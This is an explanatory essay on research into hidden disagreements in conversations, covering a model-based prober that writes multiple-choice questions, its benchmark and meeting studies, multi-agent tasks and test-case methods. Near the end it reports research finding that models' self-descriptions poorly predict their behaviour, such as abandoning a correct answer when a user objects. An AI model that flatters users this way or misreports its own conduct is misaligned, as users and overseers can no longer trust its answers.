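The engineer can't report a disagreement he doesn't know about, but he can say which software he plans to study. Liu and colleagues therefore use a language model, which they call a prober, to write a few multiple-choice questions based on the transcript and the participants' stated roles. Each participant answers alone. For the Torch conversation, one question might be which library the engineer should learn, with Lua-Torch and PyTorch among the options. If the lead and the engineer choose different options, their answers reveal the disagreement.

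With fixed options, a program can check whether two answers match by comparing letters, whereas with free-text answers someone would have to judge whether differently worded replies meant the same thing. But the options are also made of words, so two people could choose the same one and understand it differently, as they could with the replacement words in Chalmers's test.

Formally, each participant *i* has a public profile *r*ᵢ (such as a job title), private aims *g*ᵢ and unstated assumptions *a*ᵢ. Let τ be the conversation and *u*(τ) the words spoken in it. For any issue ι at stake in the conversation, the participant comes away with a view of what was agreed:

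*c*ᵢ(ι) = *C*(ι; *r*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *u*(τ))

*C* stands for whatever process turns these things into a commitment. If the conversation ended in apparent agreement, its hidden disagreements are the issues on which at least two participants came away with different commitments:

*M*(τ) = {ι : *c*ᵢ(ι) ≠ *c*ⱼ(ι) for some *i* ≠ *j*}

In the Torch conversation, one such issue is what the engineer will study. The lead's value for it is Lua-Torch and the engineer's is PyTorch, so the issue belongs to *M*(τ).

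This definition is broader than false agreement. Two colleagues who agree to meet "in the morning", one expecting nine o'clock and the other ten, have a hidden disagreement even if either time would suit them both. The definition also covers differences that don't involve the meaning of a word, such as different expectations about who will book the room.

### Scoring the questions

Nobody can list every hidden disagreement in a real conversation, so Liu and colleagues built a test from artificial ones. GPT-5.4 first generated two fictional coworkers and up to four points they unknowingly disagreed on. It then wrote the dialogue of their meeting, under instructions never to let either of them spell out what they meant. The test set contains 300 of these dialogues, on subjects including medicine, business and law. Two doctoral students rated how natural 60 of them sounded, giving an average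 of 2.39 out of 3.

The participants in the test are simulated too. Gemini 3 Flash answers the prober's questions as each participant, with that person's private aims and assumptions in its instructions. GPT-5.4 then checks every question that drew different answers. It rejects a question if the difference is only noise, if the speakers had openly debated the point, or if an earlier question had already found the same disagreement.

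Precision is the share of a prober's questions that find a planted disagreement. (The calculation leaves out questions that find a genuine disagreement nobody planted.) Recall is the share of the planted disagreements that the questions find. A prober could raise its recall by asking about everything, at the cost of precision, or raise its precision by asking only one safe question, at the cost of recall. The F1 score combines the two:

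F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. With a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 25 percent, F1 is 40 percent.

In one test dialogue, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, discuss software that looks for insider trading. They agree to reduce "redundant output", but Nina wants fewer cases that repeat the same story, while Leo wants to remove repeated links from the underlying data. GPT-5.4 had planted this disagreement and three others, including one about what "refresh the graph" means. A prober that Liu and colleagues had trained for the task asked five questions. Four questions each found a different planted disagreement and the fifth repeated one, so the prober had 80 percent precision, 100 percent recall and an F1 of 89 percent.

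GPT-5.4, acting as a prober, asked twelve questions about the same dialogue and scored zero. Both participants gave the same answer to six of them. Three found real disagreements that were not on the planted list. The other three were about two planted disagreements, but the judge rejected them on the grounds that the transcript already showed the difference, even though it had accepted the trained prober's questions about the same two. If the judge had accepted one question about each, GPT-5.4's F1 would have been about 31 percent. Scores for single dialogues are therefore unreliable, and averages over 300 dialogues are safer only if the judge's mistakes don't favour one prober.

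### What was missing from the transcript

Liu and colleagues tested nine general models. They compared their method with simply asking a model to list the hidden disagreements in the dialogue. They also gave three of the models the participants' private aims, assumptions and unspoken thoughts. The table shows average F1 scores:

| Model | Listing disagreements | Writing questions | Writing questions, with private context |
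|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 43.0% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% | 76.4% |
| IoA-Prober-8B (trained) | Not tested | 51.8% | Not tested |

All nine models did better by writing questions than by listing differences. This is probably because a question only has to locate a difference, and the participants' answers then supply the information the model would need to describe it but lacks.

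Private context helped far more. The small Qwen3-8B with private context easily beat GPT-5.4 without it. Since GPT-5.4 had planted the disagreements in the participants' assumptions, a model that reads those assumptions has almost been given the answers. The result still shows that the main obstacle was missing information, not weak reasoning. A stronger model may be better at guessing what a lead with an old client means by "Torch", but it can only guess if nothing in the conversation mentions the client's software.

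Liu and colleagues trained the prober from Qwen3-8B, first having it imitate good questions by GPT-5.4. It then wrote five sets of questions for each training dialogue, and they adjusted it to make the sets with higher F1 scores more likely. This raised its score from 28.0 to 51.8 percent, about level with GPT-5.4 (the difference could be due to chance). Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, because GPT-5.4 also wrote the training dialogues and the simulated participants came from the same model.

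Different answers don't always reveal a real difference. On the test set, 1,102 of the trained prober's 1,336 questions drew different answers, and the judge dismissed 112 of those, about one in ten, as noise. A user whose answer differs from an assistant's has reason to ask why before concluding that they disagree.

### Eighteen meetings

The better evidence comes from 18 real working meetings with 43 participants who had already worked together on the topic. Most of the meetings concerned research or software, and they lasted 35 minutes on average. Three prober models read each transcript without being told the participants' roles, and each wrote a set of questions. The participants answered all three sets alone, without knowing which model had written which. They then saw which questions had divided them and marked each one as a genuine hidden disagreement or not.

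The trained prober found 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. These figures count a disagreement as confirmed if a single participant called it genuine. Stricter rules give lower numbers:

| Who called the disagreement genuine | Trained prober | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 2.89 | 1.89 | 1.67 |
| A majority | 1.89 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
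| Everyone | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the lenient rule because only the person with the unusual interpretation may recognise a hidden disagreement. That might be true during the meeting, but all the participants knew which questions had divided them by the time they voted, so the majority figure seems safer. The trained prober is ahead under every rule, and 27 of the 43 participants chose its questions as the best set.

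Even the strictest figure suggests that colleagues who know each other often leave a meeting with at least one difference they haven't noticed. It doesn't show how often these differences matter, because nobody followed the projects to see whether anything went wrong. The differences also weren't all false agreements. Participants could call a disagreement genuine if the meeting had not resolved it, which might include a point that nobody had mentioned, let alone agreed on.

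### How many were about words

Liu and colleagues sorted both the planted disagreements and the 116 confirmed in real meetings by type:

| What the participants differ on | Planted | Real meetings |
|---|---|---|
| What a term means | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Which particular thing they are talking about | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| What standard the result must meet | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| What the task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% |
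| What everyone already knows or has decided | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| How to do the work | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Other | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The 24.2 percent mostly reflects how the researchers built the test. They required at least one disagreement about a term in every dialogue, and the 60 dialogues that the students checked contained 240 planted disagreements, or four each, so one per dialogue would already make 25 percent. The 18.1 percent from real meetings is more informative, although it represents only about 21 disagreements. If the disagreements the trained prober found had the same mix, it found one about a term in roughly every second meeting.

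The types are also hard to tell apart. In another test dialogue, two colleagues at an investment firm agree that a forecasting method shows "clear economic gains". One means simulated profits before trading costs, and the other means profits that would remain after those costs. They could be using different senses of "gains" or different standards for the same sense. The disagreement about "active" customers could also be either type, so the share that depends on a word is probably higher than 18 percent.

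Liu and colleagues tested whether a program could find hidden disagreement by looking for ambiguous words, as it might if such words were the main cause. The program picked the four phrases in each dialogue with the most senses in WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and GPT-5.4 wrote questions about them. F1 fell from 49.5 to 2.2 percent. A general dictionary is a poor guide here because it is unlikely to list either software library under "torch".

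The models themselves then chose the four most ambiguous expressions. GPT-5.4 scored 9.7 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.9 percent, close to the 43.0 percent it reached without this restriction. The two models picked the right expressions about equally often. GPT-5.4 did worse largely because its options tended to list general senses of an expression, so both participants' interpretations fit the same option. Looking for ambiguous wording can therefore work fairly well if the options separate what the participants mean.

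### Teams of AI agents

The same method can be used on AI agents that work together. Liu and colleagues tried it on 148 difficult programming tasks from the BigCodeBench-Hard benchmark. Two copies of a model discussed each task before one wrote the code. They also tried the method on HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions introduced in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), in which three or four agents share some information but each also knows something the others don't. When the agents gave different answers to the trained prober's questions, they had to explain their choices and discuss the task again.

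| Model used for the agents | Programming, discussion only | Programming, with questions | HiddenBench, discussion only | HiddenBench, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.6% | 25.0% | 24.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20.9% | 28.4% | 32.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 66.2% | 73.8% |

All six results improved, though each by only 3 to 11 more tasks solved. Extra discussion alone doesn't explain the gains. When Liu and colleagues asked the Qwen3-8B agents to look for hidden disagreements themselves, the agents talked for an average of 7.45 more rounds on HiddenBench but solved only one more task. With the prober's questions, they talked for 1.74 more rounds and solved seven more tasks. This fits the paradox, since agents that don't know they disagree gain little from being told to look for disagreement.

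The HiddenBench gains may have little to do with meaning. *BASIS* (2026) points out that agents in these tasks can disagree because they have different information or because they interpret something differently. A question that makes an agent explain its choice may prompt it to share a fact that the others need. The programming tasks are closer to false agreement, because both agents read the same instructions and may interpret them differently.

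### Test cases instead of definitions

Programmers have long used a similar check, the test case, which pairs an input with the output it should produce. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. The user can say which result he wants without defining "duplicate". Testing the list 1, 2, 3 wouldn't show which version he had been given, because both would return it unchanged.

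A system called TiCoder finds useful inputs automatically. It has a language model write several programs for a request, then looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. According to Lahiri, this raised the share of AI-written code that people judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), the original study, had only 15 programmers. In a larger test, where a program stood in for the user and gave ideal answers, TiCoder also raised the accuracy of the code itself by about 46 percentage points within five questions. Real users will sometimes be wrong or undecided about what they want.

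Test cases can also expose disagreements within a group. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets members of an online community design a chatbot together. The tool generates examples of what the bot would do in situations the members may not have considered, and the members vote on them. In an experiment, participants thought these examples were more likely than ordinary test cases to bring out different views about how the bot should behave.

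The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described the underlying idea in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955). He imagines two linguists studying a German speaker called Karl. One translates Karl's word *Pferd* as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, nothing Karl says about any actual animal can show which linguist is right. Carnap's solution is to describe a horse-like animal with one horn on its forehead and ask Karl whether he would call it a *Pferd*. Karl may not have an answer, though. Carnap thinks most people have never decided whether "human" would apply to a creature halfway between a man and a dog, and so don't completely understand their own word.

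The paper's abstract adds that its concept of meaning applies even to a robot. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen tries this with a language model, giving it a definition and a description of something and asking whether the definition covers it. This tests whether the model can apply a definition it is given, so a questioner who wants to find out what the model already means by a word has to leave the definition out.

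### One question about "active"

None of these studies tested a user and an assistant who had just talked to each other. Such pairs may need this check more than colleagues do. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, which found that people are less likely to start clearing up a misunderstanding when they know they are talking to an artificial agent.

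After the user and the assistant have agreed that most of the customers are active, each could answer this question separately:

*Customer 4 logged in yesterday but last bought something two months ago. When we said that most of our customers are active, did customer 4 count as active?*

*A. Yes. B. No. C. I hadn't decided.*

The user would choose B and the assistant would choose A. Asking about customer 1 would not reveal the disagreement, because that customer is active in both senses. Option C matters because a user who has never thought about such customers would otherwise have to invent a rule, and the answer would look like a disagreement that existed before the question was asked.

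The difficulty is knowing to ask about customer 4. A program could find her the way TiCoder finds inputs, by writing several database queries for "active customers" and looking for people whom some queries include and others don't. If it writes one query for purchases and one for logins, the results will differ on customers 4 to 7. If it writes only login queries, they will all return the same seven people, and the program will have no reason to ask. *ROSE* (2026), which concerns how to evaluate such queries, gives a similar example in which "How many new customers this year?" has two acceptable queries, one counting first sign-ups and the other first purchases.

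Carnap's unicorn example suggests a second question, about a customer who orders by telephone and never logs in. Every customer who bought something this month also logged in, so the existing ten can't show how either side would classify such a person. The user would count that person as active and the assistant would not. They might agree on every current customer next month and still disagree when the first telephone order arrives. As Lahiri says of programs, passing any finite number of tests doesn't guarantee the right result on the next case.

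The user has to answer the question himself, because nobody has written down what he assumes. In the benchmark, a model could play each participant because its instructions listed that person's assumptions. A model answering for this user would probably use its own interpretation of "active" and report that they agree.

The assistant should answer without seeing the user's answer, which it might simply adopt. It should also answer from a copy of the original conversation, since a new conversation would lack whatever led it to count logins. Asking again with the options in a different order would show whether its choice depends on their position.

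Even then, the answer might not match what the assistant did. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the predictions with the models' actual behaviour. The correlation averaged 0.04, which is close to zero. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. When models describe themselves, they therefore seem to be mostly describing what assistants usually do. The study did not test how models apply words, and saying whether customer 4 is active is easier than predicting a rate of behaviour. But an assistant that counted logins could still answer "no" because most businesses would, just as it could give a correct definition and then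 not follow it.

The user can trust the assistant's answer if it matches the list of customers behind the assistant's figure, or the query that produced it. If the answer and the list conflict, he should trust the list. He could have asked for the list first, but with thousands of customers he would not have known whom to look for. Answering the question himself first also means he has decided whether customer 4 was active before he sees the assistant's list and can be persuaded by it that she was active all along.
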